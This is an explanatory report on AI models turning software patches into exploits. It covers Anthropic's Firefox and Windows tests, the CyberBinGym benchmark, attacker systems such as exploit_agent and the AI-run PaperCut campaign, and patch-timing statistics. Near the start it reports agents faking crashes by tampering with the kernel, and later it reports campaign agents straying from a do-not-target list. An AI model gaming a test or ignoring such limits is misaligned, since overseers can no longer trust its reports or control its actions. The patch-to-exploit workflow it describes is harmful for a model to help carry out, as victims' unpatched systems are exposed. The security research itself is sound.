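Pu and colleagues also caught agents faking crashes in four cases by tampering with the kernel through a debugger. The researchers scored these as failures, but with a less careful check they could have been mistaken for successes. The real crashes showed only that agents could trigger the flaws, and the study did not test whether an agent could use them to gain control.

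### Anthropic's test on Firefox patches

Anthropic's June 2026 study tested whether models could also gain control. Xiao and colleagues used 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had shipped in February and March. Each model received the source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for each flaw and withheld the advisory and bug report. The models could write and run programs but had no internet access.

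Six models tried to exploit each flaw three times. An automatic grader applied the crash and secret-file tests described earlier, and it rejected any exploit that also worked on the repaired engine.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, produced a PoC for 14 of the 18 patches. The quickest took about 12 minutes, and 13 were ready within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of the crashes into exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was generally available, produced PoCs for 11 patches but only two exploits. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, produced two PoCs.

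The models also differed in consistency. When the researchers repeated the crash test 50 times for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 on one. An attacker with a consistent model doesn't need to run it many times and sort through the failures.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit within an hour of Mozilla issuing the patch, 18 days before the repaired Firefox came out. This timeline is hypothetical, because all of the fixes had been public for at least 90 days when the researchers ran the test. The one-hour figure also combines the fastest of three attempts at the crash with the fastest of three at the exploit. An attacker could get the same time by running several attempts at once, but it would cost more.

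More importantly, the researchers had told the model which change was a security fix. Someone watching Mozilla's source code on the day would have had to pick it out from the routine changes. The five controls in *Patch2Vuln* are some evidence that agents can tell security fixes from routine changes, but five is far too few to show that an agent could do so across a project as busy as Firefox.

### The same test without source code

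The other half of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all of which Microsoft disclosed after the models' training data ended. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models received the old and new compiled files, the public names of functions, and Microsoft's short advisory. They also had the output of two standard tools, one that reconstructs approximate source code and one that lists the functions that changed.

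Each model worked on a running copy of Windows Server 2025, logged in as a user with few rights. To succeed fully, it had to raise those rights to SYSTEM, which gives complete control of the machine. The grader rebuilt every submission from its source code and ran it on a fresh machine. Another AI model then looked for cheating and checked that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
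|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 patches: crashes | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, 18 patches: exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows, 21 patches: crashes | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, 21 patches: full control | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 18 crashes took up to six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. Its eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* reports that all were ready within 18 hours. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the pieces of an exploit but never combined them.

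Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to exploitation. Xiao and colleagues note that Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of these and suggest that the ratings, which assume human attackers, may have to change. The crashes alone are weak evidence for this, because the ratings concern exploitation. Mythos Preview also gained full control through a flaw in the lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely", which is stronger evidence.

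### How far these results carry over to real attacks

Both halves of the study leave out parts of a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine outside the browser. To take over a Firefox user's computer, an attacker would normally need at least one more flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the machine. The Windows flaws only raise the rights of someone who can already run programs on the computer, so an attacker would first need a way to do that.

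Anthropic had also switched off its safeguards, and it did not run a campaign against real targets. The grader checked exploits only against the version under test, so the study provides little evidence about the last stage, making an exploit reliable across many machines.

The study concludes that one person can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, without special expertise. That goes beyond its results. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for only eight of the 18 Firefox patches and eight of the 21 Windows patches, and each set of eight took longer than an afternoon. Security specialists built the test environment, and no novices took part. But the environment was simple, with little more than a command line and a text editor, and one skilled person could build something similar and share it. The models also had only three attempts at each flaw, and an attacker could pay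 for more.

### Results from outside Anthropic

*CyberBinGym*, from four universities, tested newer models in November 2026 with harder inputs. The agents received the old and repaired versions of 100 compiled programs, with helpful names removed and no source code or description of the flaw. They had to trigger the flaw and steal a secret file through a copy of the old program running on a separate machine. The researchers read the records of successful attempts to rule out cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them access to their models with safeguards off. The researchers also tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that had written no full exploits in the British and American test on Chrome.

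| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 88% | 85% | 64% |
| Stole the secret | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Average cost per program | $28 | $15 | $38 |
| Average time per program | 2.1 hours | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |

These results, from three companies' models, support Anthropic's main finding. Triggering a flaw from a patch is now fairly routine, while gaining control is much harder and separates the best models from the rest. Some of the flaws may not allow control at all, but that explains only part of the gap between triggering a flaw and gaining control. Of the 22 programs that at least one agent exploited, GPT-5.6 got no further than a crash on two, Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17.

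One of those programs was Apache Arrow, a library for handling data. All three agents made it crash in the same way. Opus 5 concluded that the flaw would only let an attacker read memory, and Kimi K3 found no useful way to overwrite anything. GPT-5.6 did the kind of work that used to require an expert. It kept changing the input until it could overwrite memory, worked out what the program would do with the altered data, and took control.

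GPT-5.6's exploits cost about $140 each, including the money spent on programs it failed to exploit. That is far less than $2,000, but the targets were easier because the researchers had built them without several standard protections. When they added these protections to the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, it succeeded on only two. Wijayadi and colleagues caution that chance and technical failures account for some of the drop. Even so, the 20% success rate is probably too high for well-protected software.

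GPT-5.6 also exploited more programs when it was given more reasoning or more attempts. On a sample of 20 programs, it wrote no exploits with extended reasoning switched off, which cost $2 per program, and five with it set to the maximum, which cost $31. With three attempts at each program, it exploited 25% at least once, compared with an average of 12% for a single attempt. A success rate from a single run can therefore underestimate how often an attacker who is willing to pay for several would succeed.

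### How much the patch itself helps

The same researchers tested how much of the agents' success came from the patch. They gave GPT-5.6 the old versions of 20 programs, with and without the repaired versions. Adding the repaired versions raised the share of flaws it triggered from 55% to 90% and the share of programs it exploited from 10% to 25%, at a slightly lower cost. The increase in exploited programs, from two to five, could partly be luck.

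The agents' records are better evidence. In 17 of the 26 successful attempts, comparing the versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven others, the comparison affected the search, but the agent exploited a different flaw. In four of those seven, GPT-5.6 judged the repaired flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version.

This makes it harder to have one rule for known flaws and another for unknown ones. Suppose an assistant is allowed to write exploits for published flaws, and a user gives it the Tidewell patch. If the length check doesn't lead to an exploit, a capable agent may write one for a different flaw. If that flaw is still in the current version and nobody has reported it, the user now has a zero-day exploit, even though they asked only about a published flaw.

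Written descriptions mattered less. On 50 programs, adding a description of the flaw didn't improve GPT-5.6's results, and its exploit rate fell slightly, from 24% to 20%. The description helped Kimi K3 a little, raising its rate of triggering flaws from 64% to 70% and giving it one exploit. In 2024, Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 flaws with descriptions and only one without them. The two tests used very different software, but the comparison suggests that strong models can now get from the patch much of the information GPT-4 needed from a description. A vendor therefore probably gains little by keeping the CVE record vague once a patch is out.

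Kimi K3's results also show that open-weight models raise the baseline, since a determined user can often trigger a patched flaw with a model that no company can withdraw. Kimi K3 was a poor substitute for GPT-5.6 when the goal was to gain control, and it took longer and cost more. Both comparisons will change as open models improve, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models than those tested here.

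### An attacker's patch-to-exploit system

In early September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not yet seen criminals or spies use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). They announced the first case on 16 November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, a system that used several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running locally.

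The system compared popular web applications before and after patch announcements, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, without a person approving the steps. The server also held data stolen from victims and tools for use after a break-in. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had written notes in Russian in a settings file.

It is less clear what exploit_agent achieved. The operator's notes called it a "pilot", and Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google did not explicitly connect the stolen data to any exploit the system had written. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, went further in Information Age's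 *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example her team had found of an attacker automating everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorized access. The published evidence shows that somebody built such a system and pointed it at real websites, but not how often it worked.

Google also explains why attackers would start with patched flaws. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, an AI looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program, while one working from a patch has much less to read, mainly the versions before and after the patch and the vendor's notes. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) also lists published research and proof-of-concept code among the material. It reports that in August security researchers used models to build working exploits for PaperCut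 within a day of disclosure.

Many people who try to turn a patch into a working exploit still fail. After official patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of proof-of-concept exploits appeared online that did not work, and Google's analysts think AI models probably wrote them. Security teams had to check each one. It has become very easy to produce something that looks like an exploit, but producing one that works still takes a strong model, a good test environment, or a skilled person.

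### When the information is public but the work isn't

Someone who asks an assistant to exploit a newly patched flaw can truthfully say that the flaw is public. But if no working exploit is public, they are asking for labour that used to be scarce, so the model can help them a lot without revealing any secret.

In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview would have raised an attacker's chance of getting an exploit from 2 in 18 to 8 in 18, a gain of 33 percentage points, if their best alternative was Opus 4.8. The gain could be larger if the attacker couldn't get past Opus 4.8's safeguards. On the compiled programs in *CyberBinGym*, moving from Kimi K3 to GPT-5.6 would have raised the chance from zero to one in five. These flaws all had patches, and a rule that treated every published flaw as safe would have allowed all of this help.

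Experts benefit too, mainly because they can produce more exploits. Mythos Preview produced eight Windows exploits in less than a day. At an illustrative three weeks per exploit, an expert would need 24 weeks to produce the same number.

Refusing to write an exploit in the first days after a patch may delay an attack until more systems have the update. Xiao and colleagues write that once a patch is out, an exploit is often "simply a matter of time". The likelihood that somebody else will write it is a good reason for assistants to stop refusing eventually, but a weak reason to help in those first days.

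Defenders also want to know what a patch fixes. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest using the same abilities to examine software that comes without source code, decide which patches are urgent and test other protections. An administrator can do much of this with an explanation of the flaw and perhaps an input that triggers it. Microsoft could run a model on its own patches before release and correct its exploitation ratings without giving anyone else an exploit. Companies that test other organizations' systems do need working exploits, and they can apply for verified access.

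The evidence gives some support to drawing the line between triggering a flaw and gaining control, roughly where Anthropic's public rules draw it. Open models and older closed ones can already trigger many patched flaws cheaply, so refusing to help with that achieves less. But a crash is also a head start on an exploit. Xiao and colleagues call it one of the hardest steps, and the models in their Firefox exploit test began with a finished PoC. Someone could get the crash from a well-guarded model and take it to a less guarded one.

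The line also works much better for browsers and operating systems than for web applications, which exploit_agent was built to attack. Turning a crash into control of a browser or an operating system takes a lot of difficult work, but many flaws in web applications require no such work. React2Shell, for example, lets an attacker run commands on the server directly, so an input that demonstrates the flaw is already most of an exploit.

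## How long defenders have, and what faster exploits cost them

An exploit for a known vulnerability works only on systems that still lack the patch. Building it faster wouldn't help an attacker if every Tidewell customer installed the update overnight, because even an exploit that took a day to build would come too late. Speed also wouldn't matter if no customer ever installed the update, because every server would still be vulnerable a year later. Real organizations fall in between, so the harm from faster exploits depends on how soon attacks begin and how soon defenders finish patching.

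### How soon attackers arrive

The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. For flaws with a known first attack, Mandiant counts the days from the patch's release to that attack. Tidewell's time to exploit is eight days by this count instead of six, because the patch came out two days before the CVE record.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
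| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the 2023 figure from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Some news reports omit the minus sign from the 2025 average. The Costa Rica News wrote that the average had dropped to "under seven days" and concluded that attackers can weaponize a flaw in less than a week. But Mandiant's own summary, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), gives minus seven days and explains that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists. The sign matters because an administrator with seven days can still patch in time.

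Even with the right sign, the figure averages zero-days with n-days, so it does not describe a typical flaw. Suppose that in one year attackers use six zero-days 20 days before the patch and four n-days 40 days after it. The mean is plus four days. The next year they use seven zero-days, again 20 days early, and three n-days 45 days late. The mean falls to minus half a day, even though zero-day attackers are no faster and n-day attackers are slower.

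Mandiant's data show a similar effect. The mean fell from 44 to 32 days in 2021–2022, yet its researchers thought attackers might have become slightly slower at using n-days. The share of zero-days had hardly changed, so the mean most likely fell because attackers were using zero-days longer before the patches came out. A few flaws can also change the mean a lot. Seven of the 246 flaws had no patch, and Mandiant stopped counting their days at the end of the year. Duo reports that the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32 without that cut-off.

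The 2023 figures are the most useful because Mandiant broke them down. Of 138 exploited flaws, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers first used 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% (about 12 flaws) within a week and 56% within a month. The other 18 or so took longer. Although the mean time to exploitation was five days, a defender with a newly patched flaw that nobody had yet attacked usually had weeks.

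Defenders often had much longer, because all these averages leave out flaws with no known attacks. Among flaws from 2023 with a public PoC or exploit, 72% had no known attack. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a study by the security company Qualys, counted 48,172 new flaws in 2025 and found only 357 that were remotely exploitable, had a working PoC and were in use by attackers. An administrator who applied "minus seven days" to all 48,172 would treat every one as an emergency.

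*AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, whose mean time from disclosure to first attack was minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, down from 21.5 days for 2025 and almost two months for 2024. Geenens, who works at the security company Radware, concludes that the window for patching has closed. But Mandiant's means were already negative for 2024 and 2025. The two sources probably cover different flaws, since their means differ by about four weeks for 2025 and about two months for 2024, far more than their different starting points are likely to explain.

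The tracker's 2026 figure also has a bias that should shrink with time. On 23 July, a flaw disclosed on 1 July could appear in the data only if attackers had used it within 22 days. If Mandiant had counted each flaw in its 2023 data one month after the patch, it would have missed about 18 n-days, and zero-days would have made up 81% of the total instead of 70%. Geenens reports a zero-day share of over 80% for 2026. Attackers may be using more zero-days, but counting too early could produce a rise of that size on its own.

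These averages also leave out later attacks, because they count each flaw once, on the date of its first attack. In 2025 at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before a patch existed, and at least three more did afterwards. The flaw counts as a zero-day, but administrators who patched promptly could still keep the later groups out.

### How long patching takes

The usual figure for how long defenders take to patch a flaw fully is a median of 43 days, from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. CyberScoop notes that the median was 32 days a year earlier. The more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited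 flaw, overtaking stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. These data are from 2025, before the most capable models came out.

The 43-day figure covers the time until an organization has fixed its last affected machine, not the time until half of all machines are patched. If a company runs 100 Tidewell servers, patches 99 in the first week and finds the last one on day 43, its time is 43 days. The difference between 43 days and minus seven therefore doesn't mean that defenders are 50 days behind.

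Counts of individual machines give a better picture. In 2025, Qualys, which supplied patching data for Verizon's report, tracked 527 million instances of flaws from CISA's list, counting each flaw on each machine separately.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
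| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

If patching went at a steady rate between day 7 and day 28, defenders had closed half of the 2025 instances by about day 17. The open share was halving roughly every three weeks in that period, but at the rate of the second half of the year, halving it would have taken about ten months. Between day 280 and day 364 it dropped by only 0.7 percentage points, and some 47 million instances were still open after a year. Qualys thinks that these machines have no clear owner, run old systems or cannot be switched off for an update, and that nobody is actively working on them any more.

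The time to patch depends heavily on the type of device. The median was consistently under 14 days for laptops and other user devices, but it was 232 days for one flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches. Attackers had started using that flaw 30 days before its disclosure.

The WordPress flaws of July 2026 are at the other extreme. Wiz found that on the first day, the share of WordPress-using organizations with a vulnerable server exposed to the internet fell from 25% to 10%, while the share with any vulnerable copy fell from 60% to 50%. At those rates, the first share would halve in about 18 hours and the second in just under four days. Extending the trend for weeks would be unwise, because it rests on only two measurements a day apart, which count organizations instead of servers. Still, organizations clearly fixed the most exposed servers first. WordPress can also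 install security updates automatically, which probably helped.

Verizon's researchers suggested that the patching data may show a "speed of light", a limit on what any process that depends on human approval can achieve. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the figures got worse in 2025 because the number of vulnerability instances grew by 78% in a year and staff could not keep up. Defenders did not slow down. Among instances that they eventually fixed, the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. Abbasi concludes that only automatic patching can close the gap. He works for Qualys, which sells automatic patching, but the figures for user devices also support this conclusion. The limit seems to apply to organizations that must test, approve and schedule each update, and much less to software that updates itself.

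### What an earlier exploit costs

A simple model shows who loses most when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose the unpatched share of systems halves every h days after the patch comes out, and a usable exploit appears on day T. On day t, the unpatched share is 2^(−t/h). Adding up that share over all the time from day T onwards gives the average number of days that a system spends unpatched while an exploit exists:

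exposed days per system = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. The factor 2^(−T/h) is the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives, and h / ln 2 is how much longer those systems stay unpatched on average. The table applies the formula to several patching speeds. The last row covers only the first year, because the total for a device that is never patched has no limit.

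| Unpatched share halves every | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 7 | Exploit after half a day | Added by moving from day 30 to half a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 days | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 17 days | 7.2 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| 43 days | 38.2 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 23.3 |
| Never | 335.0 | 358.0 | 364.5 | 29.5 |

Faster exploits add the most days of exposure for slow patchers. If an organization's share of unpatched systems halves every 43 days, moving the exploit from day 30 to half a day raises exposure from about 38 to 62 days per system. That is an increase of only about 60%, because the organization was already badly exposed. An organization that halves its unpatched systems every three days goes from practically no exposure to 3.9 days. Its speed protected it almost completely from an exploit that took a month to build, but doesn't do so against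 one that takes half a day. For a device that never gets a patch, the exploit's date hardly matters. Its owner has to replace it, disconnect it or put something in front of it that blocks the attack.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much an assistant's refusal can help by delaying an exploit. Each delay of h days halves the exposure. If refusals delayed a Tidewell exploit from half a day to a week after the patch, the three-day patcher's exposure would fall from 3.9 days to 0.9, while the 43-day patcher's would fall only from 62 to 55. A short delay therefore protects quick patchers well, but slow patchers would need a delay of six weeks just to halve their exposure.

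If attackers strike before the patch is released, every system is exposed for the whole head start, however quickly its owner installs updates, and the total exposure becomes the head start plus h / ln 2. With a head start of seven days, the three-day patcher is exposed for about 11 days and the 43-day patcher for about 69.

Qualys applies nearly the same measure, which it calls Risk Mass, to Follina, a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers triggered with Word documents. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated some 33,000 exposed machine-days. About 36% of these fell in the 30 days of attacks before disclosure and 19% in the first 23 days after it. The remaining 44% came later, when administrators had patched more than half of the machines.

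The model's main inaccuracy is in that long tail. Organizations patch quickly at first and then much more slowly, so no single h fits them. Adding up the 2025 patching curve gives about 70 exposed days per instance over the first year, close to the model's 62 for h = 43, but about half of those 70 days come after day 91. On the real curve, an exploit that arrives at half a day instead of day 30 adds about 16 exposed days, compared with the model's 23. This figure is approximate because the curve starts when CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after the patch.

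The model also counts every exposed day as equally dangerous. But attackers who scan the whole internet may reach every vulnerable server within hours of having a working exploit, and then the share unpatched at that moment matters far more than the share on later days. Half a day after the patch, the unpatched share is 89% for the three-day patcher and 99% for the 43-day patcher, so a mass attack then would do almost as much damage to the faster organization as to the slower one. Patching speed matters much more by day 30, when the shares are 0.1% and 62%.

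### The PaperCut campaign

Many schools run PaperCut, the print-management program, on their own servers. On 27 August 2026 its maker warned that attackers were already using unpatched flaws in it. According to *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*, by the security firm watchTowr, the company released an emergency patch the next day, and a second one after watchTowr found a way around the first. Together, two flaws let anyone who could reach a PaperCut server over the internet run commands on it without logging in.

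watchTowr had PaperCut honeypots online and saw the first attacks on them on 30 August. Early the next morning, one attacker tried to install remote-control software on a honeypot and failed because of a bug. The attacker came back 52 minutes later with a corrected version, which worked. Eighteen seconds after that, somebody connected from another address and began looking through the files, with pauses that suggested a person reading the results. The visitor seems to have noticed signs of a decoy and left.

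About eleven hours later, a different attacker started from scratch. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks through a network of sensors, traced this campaign to an operator who probably speaks Russian. The operator ran hundreds of AI agents in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and none from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
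| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads PaperCut's advisory and the versions from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 16:35 | They build a test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | They run commands on the first real victim's server, in Australia |
| 21:00 | They have control of that victim's Windows domain |
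| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign begins, with 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | The total passes 223 servers |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last observed break-in |

The first break-in came just under four hours after the workspace was empty, and four days after PaperCut's advisory. The attacker eventually broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Of those servers, 204 were in the education sector.

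The attacker had left a server open to the internet, so researchers could read the project's files. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which the agents recorded what they had finished, what was blocking them and what to try next, so that a later session could carry on. Once they had a working exploit, the agents merged lists of possible targets, checked which ones were online, removed those already dealt with, and sorted the failures by cause. A list of failures from 1 September covers 291 targets. For 161, the attack ran but never produced the expected output, and for 60, the agents could run commands but could not create an administrator account. The software could work on 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times.

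The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained domain control at only 12 organizations. Domain control means power over the accounts and computers of an organization's whole Windows network, and it is often what a ransomware gang needs. Where the attacker gained it, doing so took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise found that ordinary protections still made a difference, and a Cloudflare firewall stopped at least one attack outright. But the attacker had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so some of the other organizations may still have been vulnerable.

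The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on the list. GreyNoise blames agents that strayed from their instructions. Blackpoint Cyber found that the list changed during the campaign, which could explain some of the 20.

Faster patching would have prevented much of this. The main wave began about four days after the emergency patches. In the model, an organization that halves its unpatched share every 43 days still has 94% of its systems open at that point. Halving it every three days leaves 40% open, and halving it every 18 hours, the rate for the exposed WordPress servers, leaves about 2%. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 31 August, so even a three-day official deadline from that date would have expired after the last observed break-in.

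The case also shows that later exploits can do harm even when the time to exploit is negative. The PaperCut flaws would count as zero-days in statistics like Mandiant's, because others had attacked them before any patch existed. But this attacker used an exploit to break into all 440 servers after the patch came out. Writing that exploit for somebody on 31 August would have been extremely dangerous, even though the flaws were public, patched and already under attack.

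### Faster and cheaper, but not new

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Blackpoint Cyber similarly concluded that AI's greatest effect in the PaperCut campaign was to reduce the human work of researching, debugging, tracking and retrying.

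Some of this speedup predates AI agents. Mandiant's mean time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023. Verizon credits AI with cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Better organization has also made criminals faster. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to another group. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

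An assistant that writes exploits adds little for zero-days and the n-days that professional attackers want most, because professionals had closed the gap on those before AI agents arrived. But other n-days still take time to exploit. In 2023, attackers took more than a month to exploit about 18 of the 41 n-days they used. Qualys cites a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's server software, which attackers first used 71 days after disclosure. The average organization took 242 days to fix it, so many were still vulnerable when the attacks began, but those that patched within ten weeks were safe from the known attacks. AI agents threaten this kind of delay, which exists because nobody skilled has yet found the time to write the exploit.

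The PaperCut case supports both sides of the argument. Other attackers had working exploits before the AI campaign began, and at least one of them appears to have explored a compromised server by hand. The agents invented nothing, but they apparently let one operator go from an advisory to hundreds of victims in two days and keep track of every failed attempt. In the formula for added harm, the main change was probably in how many exposed systems one attacker could reach in time, which a test of whether a model can write a single exploit would not measure.

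Refusals by Claude or GPT did not stop this attacker, because a DeepSeek model was good enough for two flaws in a web application. PaperCut is therefore weak evidence about harder targets, such as browsers, where the best closed models still had a large lead in July. The British agency also found that attackers were using illicitly resold model access as well as cheap open models. Attackers who can do everything they want with a free model have little reason to buy such access, so at least some seem to think the restricted models are worth paying for.

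## Finding unknown flaws, and flaws that are only half known

Until 5 February 2026, only one researcher knew about Tidewell's flaw, so customers had no patch to install. Security products had no signature (a pattern that identifies a particular attack) because nobody had attacked yet. The vendor had received no report, so it had no deadline for a fix. General protections might still have stopped an intruder, as a firewall did in the PaperCut campaign, but what happened next depended mostly on whether the researcher wanted to get the flaw fixed or use it to break in. Someone whose AI model finds an unreported flaw has the same choice.

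### What models find, and what they can exploit

Models are much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's model found in about a month of searching. The researchers gave each copy of the model an open-source program on a machine cut off from the internet, with a short request to look for a vulnerability.

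| Where the flaw was | Age | What it allows | Did the model exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crashing machines over a network | It found only a way to crash them |
| FFmpeg, a library for handling video | 16 years | Writing a few bytes where the program shouldn't | No, and Anthropic thinks it would be hard |
| Software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart | Not published | Writing into the host computer's memory | No |
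| Linux kernel, flaws that an attacker can reach over a network | Not published | Writing outside the permitted memory | No, despite several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, flaws open to a logged-in user | Not published | Gaining full control of the machine | Yes, nearly a dozen times, by combining two to four flaws |
| FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers | 17 years | Gaining full control from anywhere on the internet | Yes |

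In the FreeBSD case, the model found the flaw and wrote a working exploit in several hours, without help after the first request. An outside company had used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but that model needed human guidance. The new exploit was also useful for defense, because only the model's attempt showed Anthropic's researchers that a standard protection didn't apply here. From reading the code, they might have assumed that the protection would block any attack.

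A larger test shows the same split. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each on a five-point severity scale. Opus 4.6 produced around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in the third, but never took control of a program. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two mildest grades and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

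The searches were cheap by professional standards. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit in the morning, but they don't say how often such attempts failed.

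Anthropic then gave the model, under the name Project Glasswing, to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

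In late 2026, researchers found alarming flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The two main flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Wiz, reports that every PHP version of the last decade has at least one of the flaws it describes. An article in The Vanguard USA, also titled *PHP2Shell*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says that researchers at another company, Calif, found the flaws first and built exploits in early August, using both AI tools and their own expertise. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Tzadik told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug.

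### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

Criminals have started to do this too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes the first time Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups had planned a mass attack together. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

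Google has high confidence that an AI model, probably not its own Gemini, helped find the flaw and weaponize it. The script contained long, tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google bases that claim on the type of mistake. A developer had built an unjustified exception into the login rules, and language models notice such errors of logic more easily than older scanning tools do. However, a person could also have spotted the exception and then asked a model for the code.

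There were no known victims. Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which issued a patch, and Google thinks that finding the flaw may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with their plan. The plan was unusual because attackers have traditionally used zero-days sparingly.

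### Whether zero-days do more harm

The best evidence on how sparingly attackers use unknown flaws is old. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) compared the dates when malicious files first appeared on 11 million computers with the dates when the flaws became public. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, and nobody had previously recognized 11 of those as zero-days. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

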